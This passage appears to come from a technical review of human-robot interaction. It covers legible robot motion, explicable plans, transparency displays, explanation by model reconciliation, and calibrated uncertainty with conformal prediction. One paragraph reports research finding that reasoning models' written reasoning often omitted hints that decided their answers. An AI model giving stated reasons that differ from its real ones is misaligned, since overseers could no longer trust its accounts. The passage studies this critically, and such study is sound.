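If the gripper trembles on its way and its path becomes 10% longer, that path is about a third as probable as the smooth one, which lowers its predictability score. But the guess about the goal depends only on the gripper's current position, so halfway along, the formula still gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.68. A person watching a trembling arm would probably be less sure that it was going to either cup.

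Replanning is worse. If the robot sets off for the left-hand cup and switches to the right-hand one halfway, the probability of the right-hand cup at that moment is 0.32, and an observer who trusted the motion has been misled for half the reach. The finished path is only 7% longer than the straight one, so by length alone it looks nearly as good as the helpful bow. A score for the whole path can therefore miss a misleading stretch within it.

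Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, avoid this by scoring each step. In their model, an observer guesses the robot's next action or position, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the probability that the guess is wrong. Their method also allows the goal to change during the movement. A simpler way for designers to prevent many needless switches is to make the planner keep its current route unless a new one is better by a set margin. Safety stops must override that margin.

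The two-cup model measures cost by path length, which does not include time, so the gripper could stop in mid-air for ten seconds and still count as perfectly predictable. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest replacing this assumed cost with a model fitted to human demonstrations, $p_H$, and measuring predictability as $\frac{1}{N} \log p_H(\xi \mid g^*, s)$. This is the average log-probability, over $N$ steps, of the robot's path $\xi$, given its known goal $g^*$ and the situation $s$. If the model includes timing, a ten-second pause that no demonstrator would have made gets a very low probability. They also propose lowering the score of movements that people tend to interrupt or correct.

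How readable a movement is also depends on where the observer is. If the user sits level with the table top and to its right, they see one cup directly behind the other. A sideways bow is then barely visible, and the 0.85 from the calculation does not hold for them. Wallkotter and colleagues showed 102 people two simulated movements from one of three angles and found that the angle changed how often they guessed correctly. Only two of the ten methods took the angle into account. One of those projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view before applying Dragan's formula, so it can also account for objects that block the view. In the method of Lepers and colleagues, a robot that is sometimes out of sight can choose the route on which the observer will see it.

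A robot has less room to exaggerate its path when there are more possible goals. If a third cup is added at (0, 1.0), between the other two, the bowed path to the right-hand cup gives that cup a probability of only 0.61 at the halfway point, because the movement could still be a clumsy approach to the middle cup. A straight path to the middle cup gives that cup just 0.38 halfway. Bending the path either way would suggest one of the outer cups, so the straight path is the most legible, as Dragan and Srinivasa found for a goal between two others.

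Legible motion can also conflict with safety. In simulations by Dragan and Srinivasa, exaggeration pushed the path much closer to an obstacle than people would expect. In the two-cup example, the bowed path takes the gripper 15 centimetres further to the right, where the user's hand may be resting. The planner therefore has to look for legible paths only within fixed separation and speed limits.

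### Which intention to show

The cup calculation assumes the observer wants to know the robot's destination, but a visitor who meets the robot in a corridor mostly needs to know which side it will pass on.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a mobile robot came the other way. When the robot's motion emphasised which side it would pass on rather than where it was going, people walked more smoothly, rated the robot as more competent, and found the encounter less demanding. This approach worked best when the robot updated its chosen side as the person moved.

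A robot in a corridor has little need to signal its destination, because almost any forward movement already shows which end it is heading for. The predictable path is therefore also the most legible one, but it doesn't show whether the robot will move left or right.

People in corridors are often looking at their phones. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a number, $\lambda$, that divides the cost in the observer's guess. As $\lambda$ grows, the possible intentions look closer to equally likely. In the two-cup example, doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as halving the cost to 5 per metre. At the halfway point, the observer then assigns the right-hand cup a probability of only 0.59 on the straight path and 0.70 on the bowed path. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not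 consistently improve. Perhaps they adjusted to the robot without thinking much about it.

A robot that helps a user steer it has no goal of its own and must estimate what the user wants. For example, a user might guide an arm towards two cups with a joystick. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the arm's motion should reveal which cup it has inferred, and that the amount of control it takes over should signal how confident it is. The user can then correct a wrong guess before the gripper closes.

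### Legible motion from learned models

Dragan's method needs an explicit cost function that a planner can adjust. Many newer robots instead learn to move from examples, often with a diffusion model. This is a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path like those in its training data. It tends to reproduce the whole mix of paths it has seen, including those that make the robot's intentions hard to read.

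In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to adjust how clearly a robot's movement reveals its goal. They generated curved paths of many shapes, ranked them by how early each one made its goal clear, and labelled them from −1 for the most ambiguous to 1 for the most legible. One network produces a path for the requested label, and a second turns that path into robot actions. With the label set to 1, a simulated arm kept its distance from the wrong block about as well as an earlier system built only for legible motion. For one of the targets, the new system scored 3.88, the earlier one 3.85, and an ordinary diffusion model 3.05. All of them reached the right block every time.

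The researchers treat 0 on the dial as the most predictable setting, which is doubtful because 0 marks the middle of a ranking by legibility, and people may not expect the path in the middle. The test also involved no human observers. Similar formulas agree only moderately with people's guesses, so a better score is weak evidence that people would understand the arm sooner.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) set the dial between legible and efficient paths automatically. They call a scene ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the probability of the true goal exceeds that of some other goal by less than a chosen threshold. To save computing time, the robot approximates this by checking whether another goal lies inside an ellipse around its route. If one does, a small add-on network steers the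 diffusion model towards legible paths. Otherwise, another add-on steers it towards efficient ones. The original model stays unchanged, so engineers could add this to a robot they have already trained. This work, too, used only simulation, with an arm and a wheeled base, and scored the robots by geometry.

### When people supervise the robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that legible motion helps people catch a robot's mistakes, even though it should let them see sooner that the robot is heading for the wrong place. In the study, 60 people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes and pushed it onto the right course when necessary. The arm moved predictably, legibly or in a deliberately misleading way, and its plans were correct in either 25% or 75% of the 64 trials.

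The arm's competence had a large effect on how well people judged whether it needed correcting, but its style of motion made no significant difference. People failed to correct 11% of the bad robot's mistakes and 3% of the good robot's. They wrongly corrected 2% of the bad robot's sound movements and 10% of the good robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

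Each combination had only ten participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of legibility. Half of the arm's planned mistakes ended near the correct hole but not in any hole, and exaggerated motion does little to distinguish a target from a spot just beside it.

Legible motion changed the corrections in one respect. People who pushed harder generally placed the arm more precisely, but this link was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. A robot that learns from corrections might treat a hard push as a sign of a careful correction, and that inference would be less reliable in this case. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest predictable motion for robots that still make many mistakes.

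### Choosing between the two

A robot should move predictably whenever the person already knows its goal. If the user has asked for the right-hand cup and heard the robot confirm it, curving the arm's path out to the right only makes the movement look odd. The robot should also move predictably when it has poor information or has switched to a fallback. Pagliarani and colleagues advise that motion should become more predictable as uncertainty grows, and that fallback movements should be simple and easy to recognise.

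If the person does not know the goal, the planner can first check whether the predictable path reveals it early enough for them to react. Suppose the designers want a probability of at least 0.8 by the halfway point and will accept a path up to 10% longer. If the cups stood a metre apart, the straight path would give 0.97, so the robot should take it. With the cups 40 centimetres apart, the straight path gives only 0.68, but the bowed path, which is 4% longer, meets both thresholds. The designers choose these thresholds and should test them with people who have never seen the robot.

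With the third cup in the middle, even a path 27% longer reaches only 0.77. In that case, the robot should take the direct path, slow down before the routes to the cups diverge, and show which cup it is heading for with a light, a display or a spoken word.

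## Fitting people's expectations or showing what the robot is doing

A lamp or a curved reach can show which cup the gripper is heading for, but people also need to understand the whole errand. Suppose the robot fetching the cup leaves the kitchen at a steady speed and turns away from the sofa. Each movement is smooth and easy to follow, but the user cannot see how the plan could end with a cup of water.

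*Explicability* is how closely a robot's whole plan fits the plan a person would expect of it. Designers can have the robot choose plans that people expect, or let it keep its own plan and rely on *transparency*. Transparency means making the robot's state, intentions, reasons or limits available to people through signals, displays, records or explanations. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) explain that both approaches use a model of what the person believes about the robot, either to conform to those beliefs or to change them. They warn that designers could also use such a model to deceive people.

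### The case for doing what people expect

A robot that does what people expect does not take up their attention. The user can keep reading, and a visitor does not have to learn what a flashing blue light means. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) argues that behaviour that fits the user's expectations should need no additional explanation.

People's expectations also contain rules that no engineer wrote down. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, imagine a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan for a robot that has trouble moving around. A planner that also considers what people expect would avoid it. Zhang and colleagues have the planner minimise

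$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's plan, $\pi_H$ is the plan the person expects, and $\text{dist}$ measures how much they differ. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much extra cost the designers will accept to make the robot easier to understand.

The expected plan exists only in a person's head, so Zhang and colleagues use people's labels to estimate how much the robot's plan differs from it. They assume that people understand a plan by assigning each action to a task, such as collecting or storing something. People label each action in example plans, leaving the label blank when an action makes no sense to them. A statistical model learns to predict these labels for new plans, and the explicability score is the share of actions that the model predicts will have a label.

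Suppose the fastest plan for fetching the cup takes 60 seconds, and 30% of its actions puzzle people. Another plan takes 66 seconds, and 5% of its actions puzzle them. If the planner uses the share of puzzling actions as the difference, it picks the slower plan when $\alpha$ is more than 24 seconds.

In simulations with a rover on a grid, taking the learned labels into account made plans between 0.4% and 12% longer, depending on the trial. A program supplied the labels in those simulations, but Zhang and colleagues also showed 13 people videos of a real robot building towers from blocks. The robot solved each of eight problems twice, once with the most efficient plan and once with an explicable one. The viewers could make sense of 78% of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97% of those in the explicable plans. On a ten-point scale of comprehensibility, they gave the most efficient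 plans an average of 6.9 and the explicable plans 9.7.

### What it costs to fit expectations

Some of the blocks in that experiment were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, the plan that took the least effort was to leave a heavy block where it was and stack two light ones on top. In the explicable plan, the robot moved the heavy block. It did this extra work to match the expectations of people who did not know the block was heavy. Marking the heavy blocks with coloured stickers might have solved the problem.

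Fitting a false expectation can also be dangerous. If a user holds out a pot of coffee, wrongly expecting that the robot can handle it safely, the explicable plan is to take it. The robot's operating envelope therefore has to override the user's expectation.

Designers also have to find out what people expect. Pagliarani and colleagues refine their model of human demonstrations by multiplying each path's probability by the chance that people let the robot complete it. Suppose 70% of demonstrators steer the robot behind the sofa and 30% steer it round the table. When the robot drives itself, people stop it on 70% of its trips behind the sofa but only 5% of its trips round the table. The products are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the sofa route and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for the table route. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they give the table route a probability of 58%. People who are happy to steer a robot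 behind the sofa may be uncomfortable when it drives there by itself, out of their sight.

Corrections are ambiguous evidence, however. If nobody stops the robot, the user may have approved of its route, fallen asleep or been unable to reach it. Visitors may not know how to correct it, so the model mostly learns what the household expects. Demonstrations can also leave out details, such as how far the robot should stay from a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that the robot name the feature it is unsure about before asking for more demonstrations.

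Even a well-fitted model of users' expectations goes out of date. Pagliarani and colleagues note that people's ideas about a learned system drift as the system changes. A model fitted in the first week describes a beginner's expectations, and a year later the user may expect something quite different.

### The case for showing how the robot works

People form theories about a robot whether or not its designers help them, and some of those theories are harmful. *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2017) gives the example of a care robot. Patients who distrust it may refuse to use it and miss their medicine, and those who do not realise it has broken down may keep relying on it.

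Theodorou and colleagues start from the Principles of Robotics of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British research funder. Under these principles, robots should not be made deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". Theodorou and colleagues point out that even online technical documentation could satisfy this wording, which would leave much of the work to the user. They want users to be able to ask for an accurate account of the robot's abilities, goals, progress, sensor readings and reliability, and of anything unexpected that has happened.

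Showing what the robot is doing can conflict with giving people what they expect. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed people one of three household robots and asked what explanations they would expect from it. Most answers attributed mental capacities to the robot, and such answers were more common the more human-like the robot looked. If the cup-fetching robot said it had slowed down because it was worried about spilling the water, many users would probably find that explanation natural, even though it would be false.

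Theodorou and colleagues concede that openness can make a robot less useful. A companion robot for children, for example, may be more useful the more they trust it, and plain reminders that it is a machine could reduce that trust. This is a weak reason for hiding how a robot works when someone's safety depends on the robot.

### What happened when people could see the robot's decisions

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether a live display of a robot's decisions helps people who know nothing about the robot. Their small tracked robot searched a pen for people and had six competing drives, including roaming, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save its battery. The sleep drive could take over only near an obstacle, so that the robot would not stop in the middle of the floor and trip someone. A person who saw it stop by a wall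 would have had little chance of guessing why.

In the online experiment, 22 people watched a video of the robot and 23 watched the same video with a diagram that highlighted the active drives. A researcher who did not know which video each person had seen scored their written explanations of what was going on. The average score was 1.86 out of 6 without the diagram and 3.39 with it. In a second experiment, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person, and those who could see the live display again had significantly more accurate ideas about it. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, found a similar improvement in early tests of a version that announced its decisions aloud.

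Viewers could probably read some of the answers off the display, which showed the name of each drive. None of the questions tested whether they could predict what the robot would do next, which matters most to someone standing beside it.

The diagram had little effect on whether people thought they understood the robot. In the online experiment, 68% of those without it said they understood the robot's objective, compared with 74% of those with it, although the two groups' scores differed widely. Designers therefore should not judge a display by asking people whether it made things clear. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which developed a questionnaire about how transparent robots seem, also distinguishes perceived transparency from the transparency designers build in.

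The share of online viewers who said the robot was thinking rose from 36% to 65% when they could see the diagram, which Wortham and colleagues had not expected. Viewers did not rate the robot as more intelligent, but the diagram, which was meant to show that it was a machine, seems to have made it look more like a mind to some of them.

### How much to show, and to whom

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, grades transparency on separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5.

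| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the robot works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training, such as a simulation |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user and the situation |

The scales give buyers something specific to ask for, but they measure what the robot provides, not what people learn from it. A higher level may also be worse for some people. Continuous explanations could help someone learning to use the robot but irritate someone who has owned it for a year.

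Accident investigators need records more than live explanations. A log of operator commands and sensor readings might have settled what caused the kick in Urumqi. Engineers need records too. In *Robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report that designers have trouble working out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

A simple signal can help people nearby understand what a robot is doing. In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) suggests a light that stays on whenever the robot's program is running, so that people can tell a pause from the end of a task.

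Every kind of signal works badly in some places. A projector can draw the robot's path on the floor, but people may not see it on a shiny or dark surface. Sound reaches people who are facing the other way, but is hard to hear in a noisy factory. Speech can give reasons, but *A Survey of Nonverbal Signaling Methods for Non-Humanoid Robots* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2016) notes that it can be disruptive in hospitals and schools. Walker adds that people who hear a robot describe its plans naturally expect it to understand their questions.

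Adding more signals can make things worse. According to Walker, a robot that overwhelms its co-workers with status information is a hazard. Theodorou and colleagues recommend adjusting the detail to the user, so that an engineer might see every sensor reading while a resident sees a progress bar. Some robots have a system that alerts people only when it detects abnormal behaviour. This demands less of people's attention, but the system may miss a fault they need to know about.

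### Explaining a detour

If the robot can't do what the user expects, it can correct the false belief behind the expectation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this *model reconciliation*. The robot has a planning model, which contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of each action. It also has an estimate of the person's model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in its own model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model, and it is complete if

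$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model $\hat{M}$, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. When the two are equal, the person can see that no better plan exists. The software searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes them equal.

Suppose the cup-fetching robot has to get from the kitchen to the sofa. The usual route through the hall is 6 metres, but a delivery box blocks the hall doorway. The route through the study is 9 metres, but someone has shut the door, and opening it while holding a cup would take as long as driving another 7 metres. The robot therefore goes through the dining room, a route of 14 metres. The user thinks both other routes are clear.

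| What the robot explains | Best route, as the user now sees it | How much longer the detour seems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hall, 6 m | 8 m |
| The box in the hall doorway | Study, 9 m | 5 m |
| The shut study door | Hall, 6 m | 8 m |
| Both | Dining room, 14 m | 0 m |

Most people would probably mention only the box, but the user would then wonder why the robot had not gone through the study. The smallest complete explanation is that a box is blocking the hall and opening the study door would take longer than going round. If the user already knew about the study door, the box alone would be enough. Listing every difference between the two models, including a rug that someone has moved in the bedroom, would make the useful facts harder to find.

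The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns something new. Suppose there is also a 12-metre route across the patio, with a step that the robot cannot climb. The user doesn't know about the step but thinks the patio door is locked, so they don't expect the robot to go that way. If they later notice that the door is open, the detour looks wrong again. An explanation that also mentioned the step would still justify the detour. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation *monotonic*, and it is usually longer.

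The robot can also compromise between explaining and fitting expectations. Going through the study would be equivalent to travelling 16 metres, only 2 more than the detour, and the robot would need to mention only the box. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of trade-off in a follow-up, using maps of a simulated disaster site. The robot's most efficient plans took 5.5 units of effort on average and needed 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Compromise plans took 8.5 units and needed one correction, while plans that fully fitted the person's map took 16 and needed none. The averages come from different mixes of maps, so the exact ratios mean little.

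In the same study, 27 people judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They earned points for correct answers and lost a few for requesting an explanation. Most of those who requested one judged the plan correctly. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan already fitted their map. Model reconciliation assumes that a person can work out the best plan from their own model, but people often can't, or don't want to risk being wrong.

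Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. This is weak evidence for the explanations, because all the plans were workable. An explanation that helps people accept good plans might also help them accept bad ones, so a fair test has to include plans that people should reject.

The hardest part in practice is knowing what the user believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets the user ask about an alternative. If the user asks why the robot did not go through the study, the planner works out a route that must use the study and compares it with the detour. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes a further difficulty in that several explanations may be equally short, but people do not value them equally.

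The robot may also be wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model checks whether the robot's own model includes such an object, whether the robot currently detects one, and whether some condition prevents the action. It then explains what is missing. The user can disagree, and the system may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view or add the cup to the robot's model.

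In the detour example, the user could say they have already moved the box. The robot could reasonably update its map and try the hall, but its obstacle sensors must still be able to stop it at the doorway.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

The explanation of the detour is trustworthy because the planner actually used the box and the shut door to choose the route. The system by Besch and colleagues also takes its reasons from the models that determine what the robot can do, although the language model might match the wrong object.

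A vision-language-action model may have no such facts to report. Engineers can train the model to explain a movement in words, but the explanation may have little to do with what caused the movement.

Experiments with language models show that a plausible chain of reasons can leave out what decided the outcome. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, and neither model was controlling a robot, so the percentages do not carry over.

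Engineers can test a robot's stated reasons by changing the situation. If the robot says it went left to avoid a visitor, they can repeat the trial without the visitor. If it still goes left, the visitor was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. Until a robot does well on many such tests, its designers should restrict it to statements that separate software can check, such as that it has stopped or that something is covering its camera.

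### What warehouse workers asked for

Some evidence comes from people who have to work near robots all day in Amazon's warehouses. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper combined findings from a focus group, a shift that one of them spent moving carts, and three studies with cart-moving robots. The workers cared most about how the robots moved, and wanted straight paths, a constant distance from the walls, few jerks and no sudden reversing.

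One of the studies was meant to test a robot's turn signals. Apart from the lights, which the researchers kept asking about, the 16 participants commented on motion twice as often as on safety and four times as often as on any other feature. Their conclusions were not always sound. When the robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one worker concluded that it had good brakes and could stop for a person, although the stop was no evidence that its sensors could detect one.

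In a study of Amazon's Proteus robot, workers paid attention to the signals that made sense to them and felt uncomfortable not knowing what the others meant, so an unexplained signal can be worse than none. Some did not realise that the robot's strips of coloured light were supposed to work like a car's signals, and one suggested fitting a real turn signal.

In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out encounters with robots. Those playing robots signalled which side they would pass on, often by pretending to flash an indicator. None exaggerated their path to show where they were going. Participants also recommended that robots keep to one side of the aisle, which makes the passing side obvious without a signal. But movement alone cannot show which of many loading points a robot is heading for, so one worker suggested putting the loading point's number on the robot's back.

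They also wanted robots to show that they had noticed a person, perhaps by stopping briefly. A designer has to make sure that the robot gives this signal only when it has detected someone, because workers who see the signal may step in front of the robot.

The workers wanted robots to behave the same way in every situation, but they also wanted robots to give way to people with heavy loads if the robots became clever enough. A fixed rule, such as always giving way to someone pushing a cart, could satisfy both wishes if workers knew the rule and the robot could reliably detect carts.

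The samples were small, one researcher sorted all the comments, and Amazon had not yet tested the recommendations in the field. People may dislike what they asked for once they experience it. Still, the findings support the view of Pagliarani and colleagues that robots should show what they are doing mainly through motion and use signals only to clear up what the motion leaves ambiguous.

### Choosing for staff, residents and passers-by

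Trained staff have the least need for robots to plan around their expectations, because an employer can teach them what to expect. A warehouse robot can take an efficient but odd route if staff know why and it moves consistently. Staff can also learn a small set of signals, though they need new training whenever an update changes how the robot behaves. Technicians should have access to full records.

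Residents see the same robot every day, so it can learn their habits, and they have time to ask questions. The robot should follow the plan they expect when that plan is safe and only slightly less efficient. When it takes a long detour, it should have a short explanation ready and give more detail only on request. If the user expects something outside the operating envelope, the robot should refuse and say why. Visitors lack the residents' experience with the robot, so it should not rely on household habits when a visitor is in the room.

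Passers-by have no training and only a second or two to react, so around them a robot should do what people already expect of a slow vehicle or a polite pedestrian, and use signals they know from cars. Høystad (2026) argues in *FIT guidelines* that passers-by also want to know what the robot is for and who is responsible for it. In a survey of 62 people, robots designed to these guidelines were rated higher for acceptance than other robots. The participants saw only AI-generated images, so the survey does not show how they would behave near a moving robot.

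Høystad's advice is nevertheless practical. A delivery robot can show that it is heading for a café, but it should not display a customer's home address. It should also carry the operator's name and a telephone number that someone answers whenever the robot is out. A wheelchair user whose way is blocked would find that number more useful than an explanation of the robot's route.

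## Acting when the inputs are uncertain

A clear signal helps little if the robot is heading for the wrong cup. Suppose a user says "Bring the cup" in a kitchen with several cups, one half hidden behind the kettle, while a visitor walks around talking on the phone. The robot's information is then incomplete in several ways, and each calls for a different response.

| What is uncertain | Example | Response that usually fits |
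|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The handle could be anywhere within 2 centimetres | Gather information by looking again from closer |
| An unfamiliar scene | A folding silicone cup unlike any in the training data | Decline, or ask someone to help with the grasp |
| The instruction | "The cup", when there are several | Ask |
| Human motion | The visitor may turn either way | Proceed with more margin, at lower speed |

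A robot that responds to uncertainty in the wrong way wastes time or creates danger. Taking more photographs may show it where a cup's handle is, but will not show it which cup the user meant.

Pagliarani and colleagues let a robot act only if a cautious estimate of its safety margin is above zero. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback. The estimate is set so that the real margin falls below it in no more than an agreed share of validation trials. Suppose the robot expects to pass the visitor with 40 centimetres to spare, and in 95% of trials the real clearance was at most 30 centimetres less than predicted. The cautious estimate is then 10 centimetres, so the robot may proceed. If dim light raises that error to 50 centimetres, the estimate drops to −10 centimetres and the robot switches to its fallback. Pagliarani and colleagues also suggest that the robot gather information before any action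 it cannot undo, such as pouring.

Keeping extra distance can add little travel time. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) made a simulated robot keep further away whenever its recent predictions had been poor. Over 300 pairs of runs with a moving obstacle, this reduced the number of runs with physical contact from 30 (10%) to 4 (1.33%) and lengthened the average trip by 0.68 seconds.

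### Why a confidence score is not enough

Neural networks produce numbers that look like probabilities, and it is tempting to let the robot act whenever the number is high. This works only if the numbers are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the robot succeeds. If $C$ is the stated confidence and $Y = 1$ means success, perfect calibration requires

$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$

for every value of $c$. Of all the errands on which the robot reports 80% confidence, it should complete 80%.

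*Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between a robot's reported confidence and its actual success rate. Suppose the robot reports 90% confidence on 100 errands and completes 70, then reports 60% on another 100 and completes 50. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, so the error is 15 points. Confidence scores can have a low error and still not be useful. A robot that succeeds on 70% of its errands could report 70% every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone predict which errands will fail.

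In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied four models that build each movement out of tokens, as a language model builds a sentence. The models give each token a probability, and Zollo and Zemel tested whether the average of these probabilities predicts success on sets of simulated tasks, with 500 trials per set. Two of the models were generally better calibrated on the tasks they did well, but the other two showed no clear pattern.

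Part of the problem is that a token's probability describes the next movement, not the outcome of the task. A robot that has knocked over a wine bottle may assign a high probability to its next arm movement even though it can no longer put the bottle on the rack. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. A robot could therefore move closer, observe more of the scene and decide, just before touching anything, whether to continue.

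A robot's confidence score for the same task can also change with the wording of the instruction, such as "grab the mug" or "pick up the coffee cup." Zollo and Zemel averaged the scores over 20 rewordings of each instruction, which cut the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%. Other models improved less. They ran the tests in simulation because measuring calibration on real robots takes many trials.

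### From scores to a short list

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns scores into a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works even if the scores are badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced its use in robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo.

The language model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter becomes that option's score.

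Beforehand, the developers collect $N$ calibration cases, each with a scene, an instruction and a correct answer supplied by a person. For each case they calculate

$s_i = 1 - f(\text{correct option})$

where $f$ is the model's probability. A value near 0 means that the model favoured the right answer, and a value near 1 means that it almost ruled it out. The developers sort these values and pick the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.

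With 99 cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.75. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. For "Bring the cup", leaving out one option to keep the example short, the model might give:

| Option | Probability | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue mug on the counter | 0.48 | Yes |
| Glass by the sink | 0.31 | Yes |
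| Child's beaker on the shelf | 0.15 | No |
| Something else | 0.06 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "The blue mug or the glass?" If the mug had scored 0.80, it would have been the only option left and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

The method works because the new request is the same kind of case as the old ones. Its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old value, in which case the correct option is on the list.

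A simpler rule would add options, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities totaled 90%. Here that would also include the beaker, because the mug and the glass total only 79%. Ren and colleagues found that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives they tested.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the language model's scores are poor, but the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still chose the right plan often enough to meet the guarantee. It asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67% with PaLM 2.

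### What the 90% covers

The guarantee covers choosing the right step. It assumes that the person answers questions correctly, that the model has an accurate description of the scene, and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the KnowNo tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the robot settled on a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it would have settled on a correct plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks.

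The 90% target is also an average. If 90 of every 100 requests are clear and 10 are ambiguous, a robot could get every clear request right and every ambiguous one wrong and still meet the target. The target also counts all errors equally, so bringing the glass instead of the mug is as bad by this measure as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Designers who care about a particular group of users or a particular hazard have to calibrate separately for that group or hazard, or forbid the dangerous action.

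Even the average success rate depends on which calibration cases the developers happened to collect. With 99 cases, about one set in a hundred would give a true success rate below roughly 82%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of reaching their target.

Long tasks need a different calculation, because a robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps gets all five right only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step. This protects the overall success rate, but the robot asks more questions. When a robot arm sorted three toy foods by a person's preferences, it completed 74% of the trials, close to the 75% target, but it asked for help in 92% of them. The instructions were deliberately vague, so a robot in an ordinary household would probably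 ask fewer questions.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, such as when new tenants move into a home where the threshold was calibrated on the previous family's cups and habits. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe the same problem for robots that use conformal prediction to forecast people's movements, where crowd density, visibility or social norms may differ from those in the calibration data. Some methods adjust the threshold as errors come in, but their guarantee holds only on average over time, so it doesn't rule out brief periods of danger. Rahaman and colleagues instead have the robot observe a quantity such as crowd density, generate artificial calibration data to match it, and enlarge the resulting margin in case those data are slightly wrong. In simulation this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed calibration,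 but the method can help only with changes that the designers thought to measure.

A robot's own actions can also change the conditions its safety margins were based on. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins alter how the machines in a group behave, which can invalidate the data behind those margins. If a home robot starts keeping farther away from visitors, they may walk differently around it, so its designers should recalibrate its margins after any update that changes how it moves.

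### Vague requests and missing skills

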